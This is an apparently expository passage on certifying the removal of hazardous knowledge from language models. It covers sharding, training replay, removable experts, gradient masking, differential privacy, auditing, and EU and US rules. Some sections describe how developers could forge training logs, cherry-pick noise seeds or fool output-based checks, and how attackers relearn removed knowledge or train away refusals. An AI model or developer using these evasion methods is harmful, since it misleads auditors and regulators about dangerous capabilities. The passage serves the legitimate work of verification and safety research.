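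Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost of retraining doesn't change what a claim means. A developer can compare the model with a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model saw the data, or else call the work suppression. The confusion they describe is easy to find. For example, Wang and colleagues define the ideal result as a model that behaves like a retrained one and give about 25% as the ideal WMDP score, although nobody knows what a retrained model would score.

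For weapons knowledge, testing the model's behaviour seems to be the right approach. But this requires much more than a low score on one set of questions, because the model's behaviour after further training also matters.

Yoon and colleagues would accept a compromise that uses "data unlearning" for claims measured against retraining and "behaviour unlearning" for all other unlearning claims. All the WMDP results above would then count as behaviour unlearning.

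## Can a model be trained so that later removal is certifiable?

A developer who prepares before training can later remove documents exactly, with ε and δ both zero, even from a neural network. The developer can keep the influence of different documents in separate parts of the model, or log the training run in enough detail to repeat it without some of them. Removing a whole subject this way takes less compute than retraining only if the developer separates the relevant documents from the rest before training. Other designs need less of this sorting, but they offer weaker guarantees or none.

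### Splitting the data among separate models

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every answer. A deletion request affects only the model whose shard contained the example, so with 20 shards the developer retrains one model on a twentieth of the data.

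Dividing each shard into slices saves some more time. The developer adds the shard's data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the deleted example. With 50 slices, removing an example in the last slice takes about 1/25 as much work as it would without slices. But the average saving is only about a third by the paper's formula for retraining work, because the later stages use the most data and nearly every request forces the developer to repeat them.

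The guarantee is exact and holds for any kind of model, convex or not. The reference is a set of models retrained in the same sharded way. Each model learns from less data, so the system performs worse for everyone who uses it. The table shows results with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
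| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Starting from a pretrained network reduced the loss on photographs to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

Sharding stops saving time once there are about three removal requests per shard, because by then nearly every shard has lost some data. Removing a subject that is scattered through the training text reaches that point quickly. If 100 virology documents are spread at random over 20 shards, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about 11%. A language model built this way would also consist of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run for every answer.

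Bourtoule and colleagues also consider a developer who can predict which data people will ask to delete and can group it in a few shards. A developer worried about virology could likewise put the virology data in a few shards.

### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a method for removing data exactly from a single ordinary language model. During training, the developer logs which examples went into each small batch, the random seed and the learning rate, and occasionally saves a checkpoint. To delete some examples, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeats every later step, replacing each deleted example with a blank that has zero weight.

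If the software and hardware always give the same result for the same inputs, the new model is bit-for-bit identical to one trained with the blanks from the start. In the largest test, Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples from a training run on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. All 2.8 billion weights and the optimiser's internal state matched those of the comparison run. The log took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

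This certificate is exact only relative to a training run that leaves gaps where the removed examples were. When Abdullah X instead packed the remaining examples together to fill the gaps, the same retained data produced different weights. Either run could reasonably count as "trained without the removed data". The comparison run also shared most of its code with the replay, so a bug in that code could have gone unnoticed. All the tests ran on a single processor, while large models train on thousands, where it is harder to make every calculation repeatable. The tests also started from published models, so they cover removing examples from the extra training but not from the original pretraining text.

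The length of the replay depends on when the first deleted example appeared. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer must repeat, on average, about m/(m + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203, so removing a subject scattered through the data means retraining almost from the start. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183.

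A developer could shorten the replay by putting all the hazardous text at the end of pretraining. But the checkpoint saved just before that text would already be a model trained without it, and the developer would still have to repeat the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Exact removal may not change a model's behaviour much. In another test, Abdullah X removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors from a run on Llama 3.2 1B. The model's scores on those questions had almost the same distribution before and after removal. Abdullah X draws no conclusion because nobody had measured how much the model had learned from them.

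### Modules that can be dropped

If a model has a separate module for each collection of data, the developer can remove a whole collection without retraining. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built such a model, *FlexOlmo*, as a mixture of experts. Each layer in this kind of network contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token.

They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text and froze it. For each of seven other collections, including news, code and academic papers, they trained a new set of experts alongside the frozen public ones. Each set had its own row of numbers in the router. The attention layers, which all the experts share, stayed frozen. Finally, they combined all the experts into one model with 37 billion parameters.

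To remove the news collection, the developer deletes the news experts and their row in the router. No gradient from the news articles reached the remaining parameters, so the remaining model is exactly the one the developer would have built without the news. This removal requires no computation and no assumptions about the loss. When Shi and colleagues tried it, the model got worse at writing news, and its other scores hardly changed.

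The guarantee is more useful to the owner of a collection than to a person who appears in one article, because the owner must retrain or drop the news experts to remove that article alone.

Accuracy is somewhat lower because the experts never train together. A smaller version with four collections averaged 47.8% on a range of tests, compared with 36.9% for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5%, but needed twice the computation. With equal computation, joint training scored 46.3%.

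Dropping an expert from an ordinary mixture of experts would not be exact removal, because the attention layers learn from all the data and each expert's output affects the gradients that the others receive. An optional last step in FlexOlmo creates a smaller version of the same problem. In this step, Shi and colleagues tune all the router's rows together on public text that resembles the closed collections, which can improve the router. They select the text with classifiers trained on the closed data, so the selection carries some information about the news articles, and the other rows adjust to the presence of the news experts. For exact removal, the developer would have to skip this step or repeat it without the news, on up to 5 billion tokens. Skipping it lowered the average score by about one point in the four-collection version.

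A developer could give virology its own module in the same way. Without the module, the model would be the same as one trained on filtered text, with the same errors in sorting the documents and the same ability to infer what is missing. Unlike filtering, this approach would let the developer keep the module for vetted researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related design with no learned router, in which the label on each piece of data determines which module learns from it. By switching its modules on and off, one model could approximate five models trained on differently filtered data, but this experimental comparison doesn't prove that removal is exact.

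### Steering a subject into removable parameters

Some of the relevant text will always escape the label. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way of controlling which parameters learn from which data, by blocking some of the gradients during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version at Anthropic and its fellows programme called selective gradient masking, which is meant to cope with missing labels. It reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject and follows these rules:

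| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | all | only the removable ones |
| Labelled safe | only the core | only the core |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

A model with two weights shows why this helps with unlabelled text. Suppose the model predicts a + b, where a is a core weight, b is removable, and both start at zero. The correct prediction for hazardous text is 1. Training on labelled hazardous text changes only b, which moves to 1. When the model then trains on an unlabelled hazardous document, its prediction is already correct, so the gradient is zero and a stays at zero. Deleting b then removes everything the model learned from the hazardous text. Without the labelled text, the unlabelled document would have moved a and b to ½ each, and deleting b would have left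 half of the knowledge behind.

The same example shows why the removal isn't exact. The labelled text changed the final value of a from ½ to 0, even though no gradient from that text reached a. This change makes the model safer, but it is still an influence of the removed data, which an exact certificate would have to rule out. The developer could block this influence by treating all unlabelled text as safe and switching off the removable parameters for that text. But the core would then learn directly from unlabelled hazardous documents, as it does with ordinary filtering, so the method can tolerate missing labels only by giving up exactness.

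The evidence for the method comes from tests on small models. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, a measure of leakage, was lower for larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

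They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to remove biology. Fine-tuning on biology took 350 steps to bring the model back to the level of one that had learned biology normally. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps. A model trained without the biology articles took 325, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well took 350. Some of the slower relearning may be because the model was slightly weaker overall, since the masking made training 5–6% less efficient.

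These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted biology text. They expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering to a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

Selective gradient masking requires training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining. They start with an existing mixture-of-experts model and copy the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. They weaken the originals, then train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text. They delete the copies before release. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the other parameters, including the attention layers, so they finish with a light round of RMU.

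The score of Qwen 3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP's biology questions, while its general-knowledge score changed by less than three points. After further training on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

That comparison is limited evidence about attackers. Jin and colleagues restored the hazardous experts for the further training and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone into the rest of the model. This suits a developer who wants to keep improving the model, but an attacker who downloads the released version doesn't have those experts and would train the remaining parameters directly.

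### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also limit the influence of each piece of text in advance, so that no removal is necessary. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) did this for a Google language model with 1 billion parameters by using differential privacy throughout pretraining. At each step, they clipped each 1,024-token sequence's gradient to a maximum length and added noise to the total. The resulting guarantee applies to each sequence in the training data without anyone having to request removal, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

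The batches have to be very large, about 518,000 sequences each, for the noise to average out. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps. This took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, more than training an ordinary model seven times larger on 5.5 trillion tokens. Sinha and colleagues judged the result comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11% on trivia questions, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2.

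When prompted with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The ordinary Gemma models all did so for some passages.

For knowledge spread over many sequences, the guarantee weakens very quickly. Suppose a subject fills k sequences, and let P₀ be the probability that the trained model passes some test. Let P₁ be the same probability after training without one of the sequences, P₂ without two, and so on. The guarantee for single sequences gives

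P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ, P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ, and so on up to Pₖ.

Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · Pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The combined ε is therefore kε, and the combined δ grows almost as fast as e^(kε). The table applies this to VaultGemma, assuming that a model trained without any of the k sequences would pass the test 1% of the time. The last column uses the guarantee in both directions.

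| Sequences on the subject | Combined ε | Combined δ | Most often the trained model can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0000000001 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.000000001 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.000000007 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | over 99.99% |
| 13 | 26 | over 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | over 1 | 100% |

At 13 sequences, or about 13,000 tokens (the length of one long scientific paper), δ exceeds 1 and these figures provide no guarantee. At 1,000 sequences, which would make up less than a ten-millionth of VaultGemma's training text, the factor e^(kε) is about 10⁸⁶⁸. A direct analysis of the training noise would probably give better limits for small groups of sequences, but not a useful limit for 1,000.

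Repetition has the same effect on a single document. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Seven copies of one sequence have a combined ε of 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

A developer could aim for a combined ε of 1 over 1,000 sequences, but each sequence would then need an ε of about 0.001, which would require adding far more noise during training. Enough noise to hide virology would also prevent the model from learning any harmless subject that fills a similar number of sequences.

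### Predicting a model that nobody trains

Even if the developer can't produce the retrained model, it might be possible to work out how that model would behave. Gunn describes a scheme for doing this that relies on extra calculations during the original training. The scheme uses full knowledge of the training algorithm, unlike the training-agnostic methods that Gunn's impossibility argument covers.

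We can give each training example a number w, where 0 means the model learns from the example normally and 1 means the model ignores it. A measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a certain question, is then a function f of all these numbers. The developer knows f when every w is 0 and wants its value when w is 1 for the deleted examples. The developer can estimate that value from the derivatives of f at the point where every w is 0.

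Take the model that learned the mean of 1, 2 and 9. With a dial on the 9, its output is

f(w) = (12 − 9w)/(3 − w) = 4 − (5/3)w − (5/9)w² − (5/27)w³ − …

The true answer without the 9 is 1.5. The first derivative alone gives 2.33, adding the second gives 1.78, and adding the third gives 1.59. Many earlier methods stop at the first derivative, and so assume that the effects of different examples add up.

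With n examples, the second derivatives form a table of n² numbers and the third a table of n³, far too many to store for a language model. Gunn's scheme instead stores random summaries of these tables. The developer picks a random direction, meaning a random complex number for each dial, and turns each dial by z times its number. Training then runs with polynomials in z in place of ordinary numbers. Each weight of the resulting model is a polynomial whose coefficients summarise the derivatives of each order along that direction. The developer repeats this for k random directions and stores the results.

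To predict the effect of deleting some examples, the developer applies the measurement to each of the k stored models, then combines the results according to how strongly each direction involved the deleted examples. A single direction gives a very noisy estimate, but the noise shrinks as k grows. The developer doesn't have to choose the measurement or the deleted examples in advance.

The proof assumes what Gunn calls stability. Let Tᵣ be the table of r-th order coefficients in the expansion of f, and let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measurement is α-stable if

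‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r from 1 up. High-order effects must therefore die away quickly. For d deleted examples, the prediction is then within ε · α(4√d) of the true value, except with probability δ. This ε is a setting for the accuracy of the prediction and has nothing to do with the ε of certified removal.

The guarantee depends heavily on the number of deletions. B is about 17 for 18 deleted examples and about 126 for 1,000. If ‖Tᵣ‖ were exactly 2^(−r^1.5), for illustration, α would be about 1,000 for 18 examples and 10¹⁵ for 1,000. To keep the same guaranteed accuracy with 1,000 deletions, the developer would need an ε about a trillion times smaller.

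The number of stored models grows in proportion to 1/ε². With the constants in the proof, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 require about 80,000 stored models, each of which takes a training run with polynomials. That is probably far more than the method needs in practice. Gunn tested it with k = 500 on microgpt, a tiny language model trained to generate names, after small changes to make its training smoother. Gunn deleted all 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the model's loss on the name "max". Adding second and third derivatives to the first improved the predictions. In these experiments the high-order terms shrank fast enough to satisfy the assumption, but nobody knows how that changes with the size of the model or the dataset.

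For a real language model, even 500 directions would require the equivalent of 500 training runs. At Olmo 3's estimated $2.75 million per model, that would cost about $1.4 billion, not counting the extra computation for polynomial arithmetic. This would make sense only for a developer with very many deletions to study.

The scheme also leaves whatever the model learned in its original weights. It only produces a number, such as the loss that a retrained model would have had. Gunn warns that this kind of data deletion is not a complete solution to unlearning and can sometimes harm privacy. A company could in principle use the predicted probabilities to answer its users, but it would have to run all the stored models for every token and could never release any of them.

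For hazardous knowledge, the scheme's numerical estimates might be useful in themselves. A safety certificate depends on p, the chance that a model retrained without the hazardous text would pass a test of dangerous capability, and the scheme could in principle estimate the capability of such a model without anyone training it. It could estimate, for example, the probability that the model would assign to the right answers on a set of biology questions. Accuracy would be harder to predict because it jumps when the model's preferred answer changes. The measurement can be any stable calculation on the weights, so it could even include fine-tuning on virology papers before the test. The developer could then estimate how fast such a model would relearn the subject.

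Doing this for a whole subject faces serious obstacles. The theorem is useful only for small deletions, and the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed tens of millions of documents. Reinforcement learning would probably break the stability assumption, because a tiny change in the weights can make the model output a different word, which can change the rest of its attempt. The scheme also holds the random choices in training fixed, so it predicts one retrained model, whereas p is a probability over many.

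Estimating the effect of a few papers is more realistic. A developer who suspected that 20 papers account for most of a model's knowledge of one laboratory technique could predict how a model trained without them would score. If the predicted score were close to the original model's, certifying the removal of those papers would do little for safety.

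## Could an auditor or regulator rely on such a certificate?

An auditor could rely on a removal certificate only after checking how the developer produced the model, because nobody can determine ε and δ from the finished weights. The two numbers describe a randomized procedure, and a released model is a single outcome of it, just as one throw of a die doesn't show whether the die is fair. Auditors can test some removal claims by experiment, but only on models they can train many times. The main AI rules in the European Union and the United States don't require a certificate, and developers mostly limit hazardous capabilities in other ways.

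### What the weights can't prove

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training on different data can lead to the same weights, because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. For example, if a model with a single weight w learns the mean of its data, its average gradient on a batch containing 1 and 9 is w − 5. A batch containing 4 and 6 has the same average gradient, so both batches change w by the same amount. A developer told to remove the 9 could leave the model unchanged and claim that the step had used 4 and 6.

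Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An exact match is rare with real data, but large batches from the same source have nearly equal average gradients. To hide the use of one image in training a small digit classifier, the researchers drew many batches without it and kept the one whose training step ended closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the two sets of weights were about 0.000001 apart.

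Forging also weakens the remedy of having the developer log every batch and the weights after each step. An auditor can repeat a logged step and check that it produces the next set of weights. But different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors, and a forged step may fall within that tolerance.

A strict auditor would probably catch known types of forgery. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors that hardware causes and found that existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved under certain assumptions that a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery.

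A log should be better evidence that a subject was removed than that one record was. If a document appeared in one of 100,000 training steps, an auditor who repeats 1,000 random steps has a 1% chance of checking the right one. A subject that fills 8% of the documents appears in almost every large batch, so a developer would have to forge nearly the whole log to hide it. The replacement batches would also have to imitate the effect of many virology documents rather than a single digit.

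Thudi and colleagues are right that somebody must verify that the developer ran the certified procedure. They also conclude that their result invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning, but that goes too far for an (ε, δ) certificate, which compares the distributions that two stated procedures produce, not two particular sets of weights.

For noisy fine-tuning, an auditor would have to confirm that the retain set contained none of the forget set, that the code clipped the model and the gradients as stated, and that the noise was random. The noise is the hardest to check. A developer could run the procedure with a thousand different random seeds and release the model that retains the most of the forget set. The proof doesn't cover that choice, and the released file wouldn't reveal it. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the seed, but would then know the noise, and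 the certificate would no longer guarantee that the removed data is hidden from the auditor. This is a problem for patients' records but matters less for weapons knowledge, as long as the auditor keeps the seed secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way round this, because they let a developer show that it carried out a stated computation without revealing the data or the noise. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system for unlearning, with defences against two known forging methods. But the proofs take a lot of computation, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls earlier proofs of exact unlearning impractical because they have to cover a full retraining.

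Testing only the model's answers takes less work but is easy to cheat. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled output-based checks about 97% of the time without removing anything from the internal representations of image classifiers. An auditor therefore needs access to the model's internals.

### Turning guesses into a bound on ε

An auditor who can run the whole procedure many times can measure some of the information it leaks about the removed data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues published a method for this in July 2026. The auditor sets aside a pool of batches. In each run, a random half of the pool goes into the training data, and the developer's code trains a model and then unlearns that half. The auditor studies the unlearned model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the removal is perfect, the guesses can't be more accurate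 than chance.

With only two batches in the pool, there are two possible answers. The certificate keeps the unlearned model within a factor e^ε of the same reference in either case, so the two cases are within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. The auditor can therefore be right with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)),

which is 88% at ε = 1. An auditor who is right more often than that in the long run has shown that ε is greater than 1.

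The auditor also has to rule out luck. Ten correct guesses in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least 0.5. A hundred in a row raise the bound to 1.7, and a thousand raise it to 2.9. Using more batches makes each run more informative. There are 184,756 ways to choose half of 20 batches, so identifying the right half once shows that ε is at least 4.6. But dividing the same data into more batches makes each one smaller, so each has less effect on the model.

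Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier for CIFAR-100 and on a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. These are lower bounds on ε for three methods with no valid certificate for these networks:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
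| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.2 |

The Newton-style method's certificate assumes a convex loss, but this classifier's loss isn't convex. An ε of 142.5 allows one model to pass a test more than 10⁶¹ times as often as the other, so the audit showed that the certificate was used outside its assumptions. By contrast, the bounds for noisy fine-tuning stayed near zero even when the stated ε was as high as 100,000, and the bounds for rewinding were also small.

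The difference between the two groups is real, but the test setups exaggerate it. For noisy fine-tuning, the auditor used six large batches and 100 test runs. By the paper's formula, even 100 correct guesses would have shown only that ε was at least 3.2. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, the auditor used 4,500 single-image batches, which allow far higher bounds. Still, a bound near zero means the guesses hardly beat chance.

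A low bound doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. In one test with a convex loss, where the auditor could use 200,000 test points, a procedure with a certified ε of 1 had a lower bound of 0.39. The main theorem also covers only δ = 0, but certificates based on Gaussian noise have a small positive δ.

The method needs many training runs because each run tests a different random half of the pool. The auditor also needs practice runs to learn how models that have seen a batch differ from models that haven't. For the uncertified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 practice runs and 10 test runs. For noisy fine-tuning, the auditor needs 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible halves, plus 100 test runs, or 1,100 runs in all.

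At Olmo 3's estimated $2.75 million per model, 60 runs would cost $165 million and 1,100 about $3 billion. A developer who could afford even the smaller audit could afford to retrain the model once, which would make the certificate unnecessary. An auditor could test the same code on a much smaller model. That could expose a faulty method, but a good result wouldn't establish ε for the large model.

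*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and instead proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs that an auditor can test directly.

### Checking the file that people will use

A certificate's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding a finished model doesn't weaken the guarantee, which still holds after any change that the developer makes equally to the unlearned model and the reference. But rounding errors during the removal procedure can build up in ways the proof didn't allow for, and the guarantee may then no longer hold.

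Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, therefore check the actual file before its release. One of their checks measures how far the file's weights are from the retrained ones, without retraining. It works for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The retrained weights solve an equation Hθ = B, in which H and B are sums over the retain set. If the file contains the weights v, and P is an approximate inverse of H, the distance between v and the retrained weights is at most

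‖P(B − Hv)‖ / (1 − ‖I − PH‖),

provided that ‖I − PH‖ is less than 1.

When the 9 is removed from the model that learned the mean of 1, 2 and 9, and there is no penalty, H is 2 and B is 3, so the retrained weight is 3/2 = 1.5. If the file contains 1.4 and the auditor uses P = 0.48 instead of the exact inverse, 0.5, the numerator is 0.48 × (3 − 2 × 1.4) = 0.096 and the denominator is 0.96. The bound is therefore 0.1, which in this example equals the actual error, 1.5 − 1.4.

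A service that handles many deletions usually keeps running totals for H and B and subtracts each deleted example from them. Rounding makes these totals drift from the true sums, so weights that solve the stored equation exactly can still be wrong. In a stress test by Zhao and colleagues, nearly all the faulty models passed a check against the stored equation, but none passed the team's own check, which also bounds the drift.

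The number format can also make the requirement impossible to meet. In one test, no set of weights stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, could be close enough to the retrained weights, though FP16, another 16-bit format, was precise enough.

Zhao and colleagues' largest test used a classifier with 3,073 features on top of a frozen Llama model with 3 billion weights, so the check covered about a millionth of the system. The check took about a second per release. They say that their reusable checks don't scale to large trainable blocks, and that closeness to the retrained weights "does not establish semantic forgetting". Their check is also designed for a developer who trusts its own records. An outside auditor would need separate proof that the developer ran the stated computation on the stated data.

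### Knowledge near the forgotten examples

An auditor who tests a model only on the exact examples it was meant to forget can miss knowledge that shows up on slightly different ones. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for people to notice, then compared how often an unlearned model and a retrained model classified them correctly. If the unlearned model classifies 80 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model classifies 50 correctly, the ratio is 1.6. They call any ratio above 1 residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten images showed it.

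Hsu and colleagues argue that this can happen even with a valid certificate. They prove that when inputs have many dimensions, an unlearned and a retrained model will disagree about an image or a slightly altered copy of it with a probability of at least about

2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 3 in 100,000. The true figure may be much higher, but disagreement alone doesn't show that removal failed, because two models retrained on the same data can also disagree. Hsu and colleagues assume that exact removal would make the two models agree everywhere, and their study compared individual models, not distributions.

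An (ε, δ) certificate limits the result of any test, including one with altered images, so the finding matters more for methods without a valid proof. To test for hazardous knowledge, an auditor would presumably have to reword questions instead of altering pixels.

Hsu and colleagues reduce residual knowledge by training the model to fail on altered copies of the forgotten images. They acknowledge that guarding against larger alterations increases ε, because it makes the model easier to distinguish from a retrained one. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a model that resembles a retrained one and a model that is deliberately worse at the forbidden subject.

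### What the rules require

Data protection law comes closest to requiring removal. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, published an opinion on AI models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), regulators may impose remedies ranging from fines and temporary limits on processing to erasing part or all of the dataset, or even the model. Another law firm, CMS, adds in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that regulators may order the developer to retrain the model. They can also order deletion when nobody has requested it, although *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that this may be technically complex.

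None of these remedies requires a removal certificate, but one might still help a developer. A regulator has to consider whether deleting a whole model is proportionate and whether retraining is possible, so the developer could offer certified removal as a milder alternative. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept an ε above zero. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) points out that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while available techniques provide degrees of it.

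The main European rule on hazardous knowledge is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't prescribe unlearning. A code of practice describes how to comply, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

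The law firm BCLP lists some of the code's examples of safety measures: filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, releasing it in stages, and giving other companies tools to reduce risks. A removal certificate isn't among them. But developers who sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and that report could include a certificate as evidence.

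The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and pretraining Olmo 3 took about a tenth of that. Researchers have certified removal only for networks far smaller than Olmo 3, so there is no working example for the models that these rules cover.

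American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require published frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

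None of these duties specifically requires unlearning or a removal certificate. A developer could describe certified removal in its safety framework, and an auditor in Illinois might then have to decide whether the claim was true. The national standards agency, NIST, published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require certified removal either.

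### Restricting access instead

Developers now mostly leave hazardous knowledge in the model and control who can use that knowledge. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

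Removing the knowledge from the shared weights would take it away from both groups. Barez and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty with dual-use knowledge, because details of a software vulnerability can help a defender as much as an attacker. They add that removal could make a model less safe in other ways. A model without knowledge of a kind of vulnerability may miss it when reviewing code or introduce it when writing code.

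A company can also change a safeguard quickly when it finds a weakness, without retraining the model. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so users may find a way round the safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights gets the knowledge too.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access as someone who steals a closed one. The developer can't check who is asking or make a user run a filter outside the model, and a user can often train away the model's refusals. Protection has to be in the weights, so the case for removal is strongest for these models. The developer also can't withdraw downloaded copies, which makes a mistake permanent, so somebody would have to check a certificate before the release.

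Publishing the weights makes the model easier to test, but an auditor still needs the training data and a record of the removal to check the certificate.

### What a usable certificate would state

For hazardous knowledge, a certificate would have to connect the mathematical guarantee to what the model can do. This is an imaginary example for virology:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Forget set | 42 million listed documents, with the rules used to find them and an estimate of how many they missed |
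| Reference algorithm | Pretraining from scratch on the retain set, then the same later training stages |
| ε and δ | 0.5 and 0.000001, for all the documents together |
| Capability of the reference model | At most a 2% chance of passing a stated test, including after a stated amount of fine-tuning |
| Who checked | A named outside auditor, with a list of what the auditor inspected |

A regulator could calculate from these figures that the unlearned model has at most a 3.3% chance of passing the same test. Nobody can issue such a certificate for a large language model today.

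The developer will probably have to revise the forget set. Barez and colleagues compare choosing what to unlearn with choosing what to reward in reinforcement learning, where developers often discover only afterwards that they specified the wrong thing. A certificate should therefore identify the version of the forget set it covers. If the developer adds documents later, the old values of ε and δ don't apply to them.

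The developer should describe the reference algorithm in as much detail as the forget set, including whether it uses training data generated by other models that were trained on the virology papers. The developer should also report how well the unlearned model performs on harmless tasks, since the certificate doesn't guarantee that it performs well on them.

The value of δ has to be small compared with the capability limit. With δ = 0.01, the limit in the example would rise from 3.3% to 4.3%, and a regulator could not get a limit of one in a thousand, however small ε was.

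The evidence about the reference model matters most for safety and would be the hardest to provide. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning is much better suited to removing identifiable data than to controlling capabilities, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability. They want tests to cover indirect ways of rebuilding an ability, long conversations and deliberate attempts to recover it. Since nobody will have trained the reference model, the developer would have to estimate its results, perhaps from smaller models trained on filtered data. The certificate should label that figure as an estimate and keep it separate from the proved claims.

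One auditor may not have the skills to check all of the proof, the code, the noise and the biology tests, so the certificate should name who checked each part and what access they had. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the released file, because the guarantee no longer applies if the developer later trains the model on anything from the forget set.
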